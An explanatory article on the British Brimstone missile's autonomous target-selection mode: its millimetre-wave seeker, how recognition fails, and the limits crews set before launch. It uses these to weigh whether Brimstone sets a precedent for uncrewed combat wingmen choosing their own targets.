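# Missiles That Choose Their Own Targets, and Whether Brimstone Sets a Precedent for Uncrewed Wingmen

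## What seeker missiles and uncrewed wingmen are, and what is in dispute

A seeker missile is a guided missile that uses a seeker, made up of a sensor and a processor in its nose, to find a target and steer to it. Usually a person picks the target before firing, but a few types don't need this. A jet's crew can fire Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, towards a stretch of ground and turn away, leaving the missile to find and hit a vehicle there.

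An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft that flies without a crew alongside a crewed fighter and can carry its own weapons. The US Air Force ordered its first production wingmen in 2026, under a rule that a person approves every shot. Officials and officers disagree about how long such rules should last, and missiles like Brimstone have become part of the debate.

### The steps of an attack

As Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. It helps to set the term aside for now and ask which tasks people do and which the machine does.

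A person or machine first detects an object, which only means noticing that it is there. The next step is identification, which means determining what kind of object it is (a tank, a bus, a barn) and whose it is. The remaining steps are deciding to attack that object, releasing a weapon, guiding the weapon in flight, and striking the object.

| Step | Laser-guided bomb | Brimstone in autonomous mode | Wingman that picks its own targets |
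|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Aircrew, or a soldier on the ground | Missile, in flight | Wingman's sensors and software |
| Identify | Aircrew or soldier | Missile, for the kind of object; crew, before launch, for whose it probably is | Wingman's software |
| Decide to attack | Aircrew or soldier | Crew decides to attack vehicles in an area; missile settles which one | Wingman's software, within limits that a person set |
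| Release | Aircrew | Aircrew | Wingman's software |
| Guide | A person holds a laser spot on the target; the bomb steers to it | Missile | The missile that the wingman fires, sometimes with updates from the wingman |
| Strike | Bomb | Missile | The missile that the wingman fires |

The order of the steps changes too. A crew with a laser-guided bomb lets go of it after a person has seen the object, identified it and decided to hit it. A crew using Brimstone's autonomous mode fires before the missile has detected anything at all. The crew has some reason to think that enemy vehicles are there, or it would not fire, but the particular vehicle emerges only in flight. With a wingman that picked its own targets, the last human act could come earlier still, when somebody sent the aircraft off with instructions about what it may attack and where. (The US Air Force says that its own wingmen will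 not work this way.)

"Picks" and "chooses" are shorthand here for a processor applying a test to sensor data and steering the missile towards an object that passes the test.

### How a missile gets to its target

A fire-and-forget weapon needs no guidance from its launcher after release. A laser-guided bomb is not fire-and-forget, because someone has to keep the laser on the target until the bomb lands, and a person who stays nearby to do that is exposed and can do little else. The crew of a fire-and-forget missile loads what it knows about the target just before launch. The missile then steers itself, using some mix of motion sensors, satellite navigation, radar and infrared.

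The term does not specify who chose the target. A soldier with a Javelin, the American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, aims at a particular tank and fires. Nobody guides the missile after that, but the soldier chose the tank.

Whether a person can check a missile's target depends partly on when the seeker locks on, meaning when it picks up an object and starts to track it. With lock-on before launch, as with the Javelin, the person firing can check which object the seeker is tracking and hold fire if it is the wrong one. With lock-on after launch, the seeker first detects its target in flight, so nobody can make that check unless the missile sends its picture back over a data link.

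Brimstone's autonomous mode is a clear case of lock-on after launch. Squadron Leader Jim Mulholland, the weapons leader of the Royal Air Force's 31 Squadron, described the sequence at an industry meeting in April 2006 (Mulholland, 2006, *The Royal Air Force’s New Precision Strike Weapon*). The crew enters a target position and the distance at which the search is to begin. The missile drops from its launch height to a cruising height and flies out. The seeker begins to search the ground only at the start-search distance, and then it acquires and tracks a vehicle.

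A missile that locks on after launch does not always choose its own target, though. With the AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile common on Western fighters, the pilot normally picks a target that the fighter is already tracking before firing. The missile flies most of the way towards that aircraft, then turns on its own radar and locks on for the last stretch.

A satellite-guided bomb flies to fixed coordinates and hits that point whether or not the target is still there. This works for a bridge but badly for a tank, which can move. A weapon can instead be given a target profile, a general description of a class of objects, and attack something whose sensor data match it. Brimstone combines the two methods. It uses coordinates to reach the search area, where its processor compares radar returns with patterns typical of armoured vehicles.

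A bomb aimed at coordinates hits the wrong thing if someone gave it the wrong coordinates or something else has moved onto the point. A weapon that recognises a class of target can also mistake an object that is not a lawful or intended target for a valid one, an error called false acceptance. Even when recognition works perfectly, the weapon treats every object in the search area that fits the profile as a valid target, including objects the crew did not know were there.

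### Where Brimstone came from

Brimstone began as an answer to massed Soviet tanks. At the time, the Royal Air Force (RAF) relied on the BL755, an unguided cluster bomb that scattered small bombs over the ground. The Washington think tank CSIS traces the missile to 1978, when Britain cancelled a steerable cluster bomb that would have improved on the BL755, and to a 1982 RAF requirement for an autonomous, all-weather missile that could attack from a distance. The government chose a design only after the Cold War, announcing on 25 July 1996 that it would buy Brimstone from GEC Marconi to defeat "enemy battle tanks and other armoured vehicles", according to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. Lord Chalfont pointed out in the same debate that the design built on the American Hellfire missile. GEC Marconi received the contract on 6 November 1996, according to a minister's written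 answer in Hansard's *Air-launched anti-armour weapon* (1999), which gives the aim as destroying tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns as early and as far forward as possible. Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, described Brimstone as the replacement for the BL755. The RAF declared the missile ready for initial service in March 2005 and full service that December.

Brimstone's autonomy was deliberate. Mulholland listed the requirements as minimum crew workload, fire-and-forget operation, several kills in one pass, and use by day or night in any weather. A Tornado jet could carry twelve Brimstones, and a crew flying fast and low past an armoured column probably could not have nominated twelve vehicles one at a time. Mulholland also quoted Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup, who recalled that it once took 21 Jaguar bombers to destroy one Soviet tank and reckoned that one aircraft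 with Brimstone could now destroy a dozen.

In the RAF's 2005 trials, 21 of the 22 missiles fired at stationary and moving targets hit them, according to an officer who was presenting the weapon at a trade event. That is a good hit rate, but it does not measure how often the seeker would accept the wrong vehicle on a road with civilian traffic.

The RAF later added laser guidance, creating a dual mode in which a person holds a laser spot on one vehicle while the missile's radar helps to track it. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* describes a missile that crews can either aim by laser or use autonomously. MBDA is the European company that now makes it.

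### What a wingman is, and who may fire its weapons

The US Air Force calls its wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. They are jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35 (Stassis 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Europeans use the wider term "remote carriers", which also covers expendable aircraft. Anduril and General Atomics won the first American production contracts in June 2026, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. Ground crews fly older drones by joystick, but nobody flies a CCA that way. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave Anduril's YFQ-44A high-level orders during manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, and its onboard software worked out how to carry them out (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

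Arming these aircraft is more contentious. Two wingman-type aircraft fired air-to-air missiles in late 2025, according to The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026). The YFQ-44A made the first American firing in July 2026, with an inert AIM-120 and a virtual target. According to New Atlas's *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026), software searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept course. A human supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer carried out the release. In terms of the table above, the machine did nearly everything, but a person made the decision to attack.

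That division is official policy. The US Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if a human always gives the order to fire during the sequence, but they are harder to reconcile if setting the parameters beforehand, much as a Brimstone crew does, counts as giving that order.

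People inside the programme describe a stricter practice. Speakers at a panel covered in Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness* said that autonomy can help identify threats and recommend engagements, while operators confirm that the target is hostile and authorise weapon release. One said his test teams make the software request permission first.

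There is also pressure to let wingmen choose their own targets, much of it because of jamming, since a wingman that has lost its data link cannot get human permission to attack. In Ukraine, drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator, as Semafor notes in *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), and British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. In April 2026 the US Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg's reporters saw the unpublished text, and in their account, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official insists that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A Spanish version of the same report in Formosa Deportiva,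 *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, says that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The rule that keeps a person in charge of a wingman's weapons is in force, but governments can change it.

### The argument from precedent

In a May 2026 interview with the Financial Times, relayed by the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Βρετανία* (2026), British armed forces minister Al Carns said that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries will not work under the same limits. He said some British missile systems can already find and strike targets with limited human intervention. Carns maintained that this was consistent with government policy, which since 2022 has called for human involvement appropriate to the circumstances whenever forces find, select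 and attack targets.

Joined together and applied to wingmen, remarks like these yield an argument with two premises:

1. States already accept missiles that choose a target after launch.
2. A wingman that chooses a target does the same thing in every respect that matters.

Therefore, states have already conceded the principle that an uncrewed wingman may choose its own targets.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about the premises. "Accept" could mean that a state has bought such a missile, put it into service, or let crews fire it in autonomous mode in a war with civilians nearby. "In every respect that matters" is broader, and the two sides disagree about which differences count. A missile and a wingman might differ in how large an area they search, how long they search, how many attacks one human decision sets off, and whether anyone can call the machine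 back. A government could also accept the conclusion in principle and still forbid its wingmen to act on it in most circumstances.

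## How the millimetre-wave seeker recognises a target

In Brimstone's autonomous mode, the seeker determines which vehicle the missile hits. To compare this with a wingman's choice of target, it helps to know what the seeker can tell apart. The RAF and MBDA keep much of the detail secret, but published descriptions and ordinary radar physics explain most of the recognition process. A few numbers, such as the antenna size, are assumptions.

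### A narrow beam from a small nose

The seeker transmits radio waves and picks up their echoes. Mulholland gave its frequency as 94 GHz, or 94 billion cycles a second. At that frequency, the wavelength is 3.2 mm, hence "millimetre-wave". Many fighter radars use waves about ten times as long.

The short wavelength gives a narrow beam. A beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's diameter, and the antenna has to fit inside the missile, which is 180 mm across according to MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023). Assuming a 150 mm antenna, a 3.2 mm wavelength gives a beam about 0.021 radians (1.2 degrees) wide, or 21 m across at a distance of 1 km. Real antennas usually spread the beam a little wider. A radar with a 3 cm wavelength and the same antenna would have a beam about 200 m across at that distance.

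Millimetre waves pass through smoke and dust, but rain, sleet and fog weaken them faster than they weaken longer radar waves, according to Army Technology. A millimetre-wave radar this small also has a short range. *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting* (Alabaster and Lewis, 2005), a keynote prepared for a NATO workshop by two Cranfield University specialists, estimates that the seeker could detect a tank at about 2 km. At an assumed speed of 450 metres per second, the missile would cover that distance in about four and a half seconds.

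### Measuring distance with a changing frequency

Mulholland described the radar as frequency-modulated continuous wave. It transmits without a break, and its frequency rises steadily by a bandwidth B during each sweep of duration T, then returns to its starting value for the next sweep.

An echo from an object at distance R returns after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The difference between the frequency going out and the one coming back, called the beat frequency f, equals the rate of the rise times the delay:

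f = (B/T) × (2R/c)

Rearranged for distance, this becomes:

R = c·f·T/(2B)

The echo from a tank 1 km away returns after 6.7 millionths of a second. If the transmitter sweeps through 500 MHz in one millisecond, its frequency rises by 3.3 MHz before the echo returns, so a beat of 3.3 MHz corresponds to a distance of 1 km. Objects at other distances produce different beats at the same time, and the processor separates them by frequency.

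The processor can tell two objects apart by range only if their beat frequencies differ by at least 1/T, where T is the length of the sweep. Substituting this difference into the formula for R cancels T and gives a range resolution of c/(2B). For a bandwidth of 500 MHz this is 0.3 m, the same figure that Alabaster and Lewis give. Brimstone's own bandwidth does not appear to be public.

An approaching vehicle raises the frequency of its echo (the Doppler effect), which shifts the beat frequency and makes the measured distance slightly wrong. Radars of this kind often sweep the frequency up and then down to separate the two effects. Movement shifts the beat frequency in opposite directions on the two sweeps, while distance shifts it the same way on both, so comparing them gives both distance and speed.

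Alabaster and Lewis list the seeker as a pulsed radar instead. An RAF weapons leader was probably better placed to know. The disagreement matters little for recognition, because a pulsed radar that compresses its pulses also has a range resolution of c/(2B).

### From a sweep to a strip of ground

Mulholland called the seeker a "push-broom". The beam sweeps the ground ahead of the missile and to each side. Each sweep covers a line across the missile's track, and as the missile flies forward, the lines add up to a strip. During the flight out, the same radar measures the ground below so the missile can hold its height. The missile tests for vehicles only within limits the crew set before launch.

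Alabaster and Lewis give the cruising height as about 300 m. From there, a beam pointed at ground 2 km away meets it at roughly 9 degrees and covers a patch about 43 m wide and nearly 300 m long. The range measurement divides this patch into slices 0.3 m deep, but the echoes from the full 43 m width of each slice arrive together.

The simplest measurement the radar can make of a vehicle is a range profile, a line of echo strengths from its near end to its far end. A vehicle 7 m long, seen end-on, fills about 23 slices of this profile. A radar can also build a two-dimensional image by combining echoes as its angle to the target changes. Alabaster and Lewis describe Brimstone's seeker as an imaging seeker, and CSIS also describes high-resolution images that go to recognition software. The level of detail in those images is not public.

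### Picking out a vehicle

The processor has to find candidates before it can recognise anything. Metal vehicles usually return stronger echoes than the soil or grass around them, so the standard method compares each patch with its surroundings and keeps those that stand out by more than a set margin. Trees and buildings can be bright too, and further checks on size and shape remove some of them. Alabaster and Lewis give an example using radar pictures taken from aircraft. A picture of one square kilometre at 30 cm resolution has about ten million pixels, but only about twenty cut-outs of 2,500 pixels each go on to the slower recognition step.

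Next, the processor compares each candidate with stored signatures. A tank's signature includes strong echoes from places a known distance apart, such as the joint between turret and hull. In template matching, the processor subtracts the stored pattern from the measured one, squares the differences and averages them. It accepts the object if the average is small enough and rejects it as clutter if no template fits. Another method compares the spacing of the 30 to 50 strongest reflectors, and in one study it still worked with 60% of the target hidden. MBDA has not said which method Brimstone uses.

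*FM/CW sensor processor for target recognition*, a US patent for a missile seeker, describes the task as telling a tank from trees and false targets such as trucks. According to Army Technology, Brimstone can attack armoured vehicles and ignore houses and cars. Size alone would rule out most of these, since cars are shorter than tanks and houses are usually much bigger. A bus is harder to exclude because it is also large and made of metal, so the seeker must rely on the pattern of reflectors on the target. Army Technology also says the missile can be programmed for a particular signature, such as a patrol boat's.

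Alabaster and Lewis quote NATO definitions that distinguish recognition, which places an object in a group such as tanks, from identification, which determines its precise type. Neither establishes whose tank it is. The requirement for Watchkeeper, a British Army drone, was a resolution of 0.5 m for recognition and 0.15 m for identification. By that standard, a seeker with 0.3 m resolution could recognise a tank but might not identify the model, although some researchers had distinguished thirty types at that resolution.

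Once an object passes the test, the seeker tracks it. A beam 21 m wide can guide a missile onto a vehicle 3 m wide because the seeker receives each echo through slightly offset beams and compares their strengths. This gives the target's direction to a small fraction of the beam's width. The beam also covers less ground as the missile approaches, and at 100 m it is about 2 m across.

The seeker also selects an aim point on the vehicle. Brimstone's aim point is not public, but Alabaster and Lewis noticed in videos of the radar-guided Hellfire, which shares Brimstone's airframe, that the missile struck where the turret meets the hull. That joint reflects radar strongly, and the armour there is weak.

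When a crew fires several missiles, two of them might pick the same vehicle. Onboard software lowers that risk. In Mulholland's "column attack", each missile attacks a different vehicle in the line, according to the order of release.

### How recognition goes wrong

In their May 2005 keynote, two months after Brimstone entered service, Alabaster and Lewis were pessimistic about radar recognition in general. They reported that algorithms regularly classified 80% to 95% of targets correctly in controlled conditions but did little better than chance in realistic battlefield conditions. The obstacle was the way targets appear on a battlefield rather than the radar's resolution. Tanks sit in dug-in positions or behind earth banks, vehicles park so close together that their echoes overlap, and crews open hatches and strap equipment to the outside.

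Small changes like these alter a signature, and the effect grows with frequency. In one study surveyed by Alabaster and Lewis, turning a tank's turret 10 degrees from the template position made recognition worse, and the researchers wanted a template for every 20 degrees of turret rotation. Alabaster and Lewis thought even that was probably too few for millimetre waves. Eighteen turret positions, each viewed from eighteen directions, would need 324 templates for one type of tank. Some later systems did better, recognising 80% to 90% of targets correctly, when their designers had modelled the changes explicitly. The direction of view was still a difficulty in 2019, when Wen, Zhu and colleagues noted in *Study on ISAR imaging for forward-looking missile-borne millimetre wave radar* that recognition from range profiles is sensitive to the target's attitude.

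Many of these problems cause the seeker to miss targets. Engineers can reduce misses by accepting looser matches, but the seeker will then also accept more objects that it should reject, an error called false acceptance.

The seeker can accept a wreck or a decoy as a target even when its matching works correctly. A burnt-out tank may keep its hull and turret, and with them much of its radar signature. A decoy needs only the right metal surfaces in the right places. Alabaster and Lewis hoped that radars sensitive to vibration might one day detect whether a vehicle's engine was running. This might also help to tell a working tank from a wreck, but it was still being researched at the time.

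Other vehicles do match, but the crew would not want to hit them. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank. Some armoured ambulances share a hull with troop carriers, and a red cross painted on the side does not change the shape a radar measures.

A radar also can't sense that a tank's crew wants to surrender, or that civilians are sheltering next to it. Alabaster and Lewis used the example of a car that might contain either innocent civilians or a bomb, and asked how anyone should program the algorithm when people cannot define the target themselves. They concluded that, for guided weapons, software that assists a human decision was the most realistic and most desirable research goal. They were assessing the whole field rather than testing Brimstone. Computing power has grown enormously since then, but the point about surrender and civilians doesn't depend on it.

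### What the test firings measured

In the RAF's 2005 trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit, a much better result than that survey would suggest. Crews fired the missiles singly and in salvoes, using every attack mode. The RAF had not yet added the laser, so radar alone guided the missiles at the end of their flight. With so few firings, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 77% to 99.9%. Some of the missiles may not have chosen their own targets, because the original Brimstone also has a direct mode in which, according to CSIS, the pilot designates the target before release.

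MBDA tested the choice of targets more directly on 29 May 2013, with a version meant to hit small attack boats. At the West Freugh range in Scotland it fired three missiles at a formation of five boats, four moored and one moving, according to AIN's *Brimstone Sea Spear Strikes Surface Targets In Salvo Test* (2013). The company's account, in gCaptain's *Missiles Simultaneously Strike Multiple Fast Attack Craft on Single Fire*, adds that all three missiles used radar and left the launcher within a second. Each acquired its own target, 4 to 5 km away, and they hit the three leading boats, one of them travelling at about 20 knots.

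This result is good evidence that missiles in a salvo can spread themselves over separate targets. It is weak evidence of the hit rate, because three hits out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. It doesn't show how often the seekers would accept a wrong target, because all five boats were there as targets.

In the 2016 trials of Brimstone 2 on the Tornado, 10 of 11 missiles hit, which gives a confidence interval of about 59% to 99.8% for the hit rate. CSIS attributes the miss to a very short-range shot that left the missile too little time to acquire its target. The trials included very small, fast vehicles and shots at the edge of the missile's performance. The hit rate does not measure how well the autonomous mode works, because the firings mixed laser, radar and dual-mode guidance, and at least one used a laser designator on the ground, according to Aerocontact's *MBDA’s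 Brimstone enhancements complete final operational evaluation trials*.

To measure false acceptance, testers would have to put buses, trucks, wrecks and friendly vehicles in the search area and count how often the seeker accepted one as a target. No such rate for Brimstone appears to be public, though secret trials may well have produced one.

A seeker's hit rate on a test range does not show how often it will lead the missile to the wrong vehicle. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that a seeker accepts a tank 95% of the time and a civilian vehicle 2% of the time, and that the missile always hits what the seeker accepts. On a test range with one tank and nothing else, the hit rate is 95%. On a road with one tank and 20 civilian vehicles, the seeker tests each vehicle once, in random order, and the missile strikes the first one accepted. It hits the tank about 78% of the time and a civilian vehicle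 about 18% of the time, and in the remaining cases the seeker accepts nothing. With five civilian vehicles instead of 20, the chance of hitting one falls to about 5%, so the risk to civilians depends heavily on where the crew lets the missile search.

### Fixed or learned, and what Brimstone 3 changes

Engineers set Brimstone's matching logic on the ground and load it into the missile, and nothing public suggests that the logic changes in flight. Adding a new class of target has been slow. In 2006 Mulholland listed planned algorithms for air defences, sea targets, urban areas and man-made structures. Trials to gather seeker data on maritime targets ran for five years before the first firing at a small attack boat in June 2012, according to Army Recognition's *Dual mode Brimstone missile successfully tested*.

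It is less clear whether engineers wrote the matching rules by hand or trained them on recorded data. Even template matching needs recorded or simulated signatures, so the two approaches overlap. Alabaster and Lewis named neural networks as one hope for the future, and researchers have since trained classifiers on radar data at Brimstone's frequency. Rahman (2023) used field data from radars at 77, 94 and 207 GHz to distinguish sea clutter from seven kinds of object, including boats, swimmers and sea lions. A trained classifier can also be frozen before launch, but its mistakes may be harder to predict because nobody wrote out its rules.

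Brimstone 3 came in two parts. Work on the hardware, Brimstone 3A, began with a £400 million contract in March 2018. Hughes, in *UK MoD awards MBDA contract for Brimstone 3B advanced software upgrade*, lists new motion sensors, an improved autopilot and a battery that lasts 30% longer. Together with other changes, these raised the maximum range by more than 20%. Brimstone 3A kept the dual-mode seeker from Brimstone 2. The programme also added memory and processing power so that later improvements could be made in software, according to Shephard Media's *MBDA receives Brimstone CSP contract*.

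Brimstone 3B is that software, under a £197 million contract from April 2020. *Next steps for BRIMSTONE 3, SPEAR 3 and SEA VENOM* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that 3B gives every missile all the engagement modes that engineers had developed over the years, at all altitudes, so one stock of missiles can serve jets, drones, helicopters and ground launchers. Neither account mentions a change to how the seeker recognises targets, though more memory and processing would allow one.

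The RAF's first aircraft with Brimstone 3 is Protector, an uncrewed, remotely piloted aircraft based at Waddington. In late 2026 defence minister Luke Pollard said that Protector had its approvals to use the missile, while the Typhoon fighter would have to wait until 2027, as reported in Libertad Digital's *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3* (2026). The last trials before Protector's clearance included safe-separation tests in the United States, which Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, explains as a check that a weapon can leave an aircraft without endangering it. These tests don't measure how well the seeker recognises targets, and Pollard didn't specify in his answer whether Protector's crews may use the autonomous mode.

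## What the crew fixes before launch

The risk to civilian vehicles depends heavily on where the seeker searches, which the crew sets before firing. In his 2006 briefing, Mulholland listed the data that a Brimstone needs: the target's latitude, longitude and altitude; the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself; and the attack pattern. The crew also decides how many missiles to release.

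It is less clear how the data reached the missile in 2006. Mulholland marked manual data entry as a future feature, so crews probably did not type in coordinates then. The coordinates may have come from the jet's sights or from a plan loaded before take-off. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, says the pilot enters the settings or receives the target area from a source outside the aircraft, though this may describe a later standard. So the person who fires is not always the person who located the vehicles.

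### Limits on the search

Because the missile does not look for targets until it reaches the start-search distance, it can fly safely over friendly forces, according to Army Technology. If friendly tanks are 5 km ahead of the aircraft and enemy tanks 10 km ahead, the crew might start the search at 9 km. This protects the friendly tanks only if the crew knows where they are. If some have advanced into the search area, the seeker cannot distinguish them from enemy tanks.

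The missile stops looking for targets at the stop-search distance. The crew can also limit it to targets within a specified area, which CSIS calls a "kill box". This limit matters because the seeker can detect a tank about 2 km ahead and may pick up vehicles beyond the ground the crew wants searched.

These limits may have helped protect neutral vessels in a 2013 trial against small boats. Think Defence quotes MBDA as saying that the three missiles destroyed vessels inside a kill box and did no damage to neutral vessels nearby. In that statement, MBDA does not specify whether the neutral vessels were inside the box. If they were outside, the trial tested the limits on the search and not the seeker's ability to tell a neutral vessel from a hostile one.

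Mulholland's list doesn't include the class of object to attack. The missile's stored signatures mainly determine that class, and it is unclear whether a crew can change them before a flight. The crew probably chooses the class by choosing this missile for the task. Since the dual-mode version arrived in 2008, crews have also chosen the guidance mode in the cockpit. In 2023, MBDA still offered "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement" as one of three modes.

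### Three attack patterns

In Mulholland's briefing, "weapon" means a launcher with three missiles, and a Tornado carried up to four launchers. He described three ways to use them.

In a **point attack**, the crew chooses how many missiles to fire, and all of them search the same area. This suits one vehicle, or a few close together, in a known place. If each missile has a 90% chance of hitting and misses are independent, firing two instead of one raises the chance of at least one hit to 99%. The gain is smaller if both can miss for the same reason, such as an earth bank that hides the tank from both seekers.

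In a column attack, the crew fires three or six missiles along the same corridor at a line of vehicles. The number of launchers and the release order determine whether each missile attacks the first valid target it finds, the second, or a later one.

In an **area attack**, the crew fires 3 to 12 missiles but supplies only one target position. Each missile's software calculates its own search area from that position, its launcher's number and its place in the release order. The real layout is not public, but if each area were 300 m wide and they lay side by side, twelve would span 3.6 km, and the crew would have to consider who might be anywhere in that span.

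Column and area attacks reduce the chance of two missiles hitting the same vehicle. The column attack gives each missile a different number to count to, and the area attack gives each one different ground. Neither method requires the missiles to communicate. But Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that the missiles communicate to avoid doubling up. He says the first variant of Brimstone finds vehicles in a "target grid" assigned by its operators. Such communication is unlikely for the original missile, because Mulholland listed a data link among future improvements.

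Counting can still go wrong. In a made-up example, a crew fires three missiles at a column consisting of tank A, a truck, tank B and tank C, in that order. The missiles are set to hit the first, second and third valid targets. If every seeker rejects the truck, the missiles hit A, B and C. If only missile 3 mistakes the truck for a tank, it counts B as its third target, so two missiles hit B and none hits C. If only missile 2 makes that mistake, it hits the truck.

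A crew can start several attacks with one action, and in an area attack one decision can lead to twelve strikes. MBDA fired its three missiles in the 2013 trial with a single button push, and Army Recognition's *MBDA's Brimstone Simultaneously Destroys Multiple Attack Craft In Salvo Firing* (2013) described not having to designate each boat as an advantage.

### One attack in time

The distances in this example are illustrative. Think Defence says early descriptions gave the original Brimstone a maximum range of 8 km, CSIS gives 8 to 20 km, and the true figure is classified. In the example, the missile flies at a steady 450 metres per second, and each setting is expressed as the distance it has flown. One tank is parked 10.5 km from the launch point.

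| Time after launch | Distance flown | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 km | The missile leaves the aircraft, and the crew can turn away |
| 20.0 s | 9 km | Start-search point: the seeker begins to look for vehicles |
| 23.3 s | 10.5 km | Impact, if the seeker has accepted the tank |
| 24.4 s | 11 km | Stop-search point: the missile accepts no target after this |
| 26.7 s | 12 km | Self-destruct point, if the missile has accepted nothing |

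The missile would take about 27 seconds to fly the full 12 km and about 4.4 seconds to cross the 2 km search window, whereas a wingman on patrol might search for hours. The tank is already within the seeker's estimated detection range when the search begins, so the missile could accept it as a target almost at once and hit it about three seconds later.

The real speed varies. A missile launched below the speed of sound goes supersonic three seconds after its motor ignites, according to CSIS, and slows down after the motor burns out. Think Defence gives a top speed of Mach 1.8, about 610 metres per second near the ground. If the missile flew at that speed throughout, the flight would last about 20 seconds and the search about 3.3 seconds.

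In this example, the crew makes its last decision 20 seconds before the missile starts searching. By then it has chosen the place, the time, the number of missiles and, through its choice of weapon, the class of object to hit. The missile selects the specific object. If a second tank were parked 10 km from the launch point, both tanks would be valid targets, and nobody would have nominated either.

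The missile may not compare the two tanks. *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors* (Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, 2005) proposed a seeker that would image the whole search area before selecting a target, in contrast to earlier approaches that judged each object as it came into view. The paper does not name Brimstone, but Mulholland's column attack, in which the missile counts targets along a line, fits the earlier approach. A seeker of that kind accepts the first vehicle that matches, or the nth if the crew has chosen a column attack, without working out which tank is the greater threat.

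### Whether anyone must see the vehicles first

The crew can attack vehicles that are not visible from the aircraft, using what the RAF calls the indirect mode. In the direct mode, the pilot selects a target with an onboard sight. In either mode the target can be to one side of the aircraft's track, so the pilot need not turn towards it. Mulholland said crews could make a point attack in either mode.

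Direct mode gives the crew more control, but how much is unclear because neither the RAF nor CSIS explains how the seeker distinguishes the selected vehicle from a similar one parked beside it. If the missile receives only a position, as Mulholland's list suggests, it might attack the other one instead.

Crews in the RAF's October 2005 trials at China Lake, California, had their targets in view. According to Think Defence, the crews designated targets through the head-up display, which projects aiming marks in front of the pilot, or with a targeting pod. If so, the results show little about how well the missile performs when the crew knows the vehicles' position only from someone else's report. (Think Defence counts 30 hits from 31 missiles in these trials, while Mulholland counted 21 from 22.)

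A crew that cannot see the vehicles may still have good reason to think they are there. Before the RAF's first combat salvo, in Libya in 2011, NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles, according to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*. The missile will search whatever ground the crew gives it, with or without such evidence. Any requirement for evidence before launch comes from the law and commanders' orders.

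The evidence also has to be recent if the vehicles are moving. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 4.5 km in five minutes. If it starts in the middle of a 2 km search area, it can leave the area in 67 seconds, and the missile needs 20 of those seconds to reach the start-search point. The crew can lengthen the search area, but the seeker will then test more vehicles that the crew doesn't know about.

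The target can move farther during a longer flight. CSIS puts Brimstone 2's range at over 40 km. Even at a constant 450 metres per second, the missile would take 89 seconds to fly 40 km, and the same vehicle would move 1.3 km in that time. Britton and colleagues concluded that a weapon with a flight time of several minutes needs an update on the way, and therefore a data link.

### Between launch and impact

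A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers about 280 m in 20 seconds, so one that was outside the search area at launch can be inside it when the seeker starts searching. In the same time, friendly troops may advance into the area, the tank's crew may climb out and surrender, or another weapon may destroy the tank first.

The original Brimstone had no data link, so nobody could redirect it or call it off after launch. In the example above, a crew that learned of the bus five seconds after launch could do nothing, even though the search would not begin for another 15 seconds.

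Technology for changing a weapon's target in flight was already in development. New Atlas described a trial in which weapons released from a Tornado received new target coordinates twice during flights of 30 to 60 seconds and steered to them. The defence research company QinetiQ ran the work for the Ministry of Defence under a programme that began in January 2005. Those weapons flew to coordinates, so the trial did not show that a missile searching for its own target could be called off. CSIS's *Spear 3* reports that in 2009 the ministry set a requirement for a longer-range missile with a two-way data link for retargeting after launch. MBDA's 2023 specifications for Brimstone list inertial navigation for mid-flight and no data link, so the current missile probably still lacks one.

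The self-destruct point partly makes up for this, because the crew knows roughly how far the missile can go. Without it, a missile that found no target would fly on until it hit the ground, perhaps in a village beyond the search area. Fragments still fall near the self-destruct point, so the crew also has to consider who might be there. The self-destruct point doesn't help when the seeker has accepted the wrong vehicle, because the missile hits that vehicle before it reaches the point.

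## When the autonomous mode was withheld and when it was used

Forces did not use the original Brimstone in the war in Afghanistan because nobody could call it back after launch. The rules of engagement there required a person to watch the target until impact, and a missile that picked a vehicle in flight could not meet that requirement.

### Afghanistan and the laser

Civilians and fighters mixed in Afghanistan, and radar could not tell them apart. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a school bus full of children has much the same microwave signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. A radar with 0.3 m resolution could probably distinguish those two, because a bus is much longer than a pickup. A better example is two identical pickups, one carrying insurgents and the other farmers, because no improvement in resolution would help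 distinguish them.

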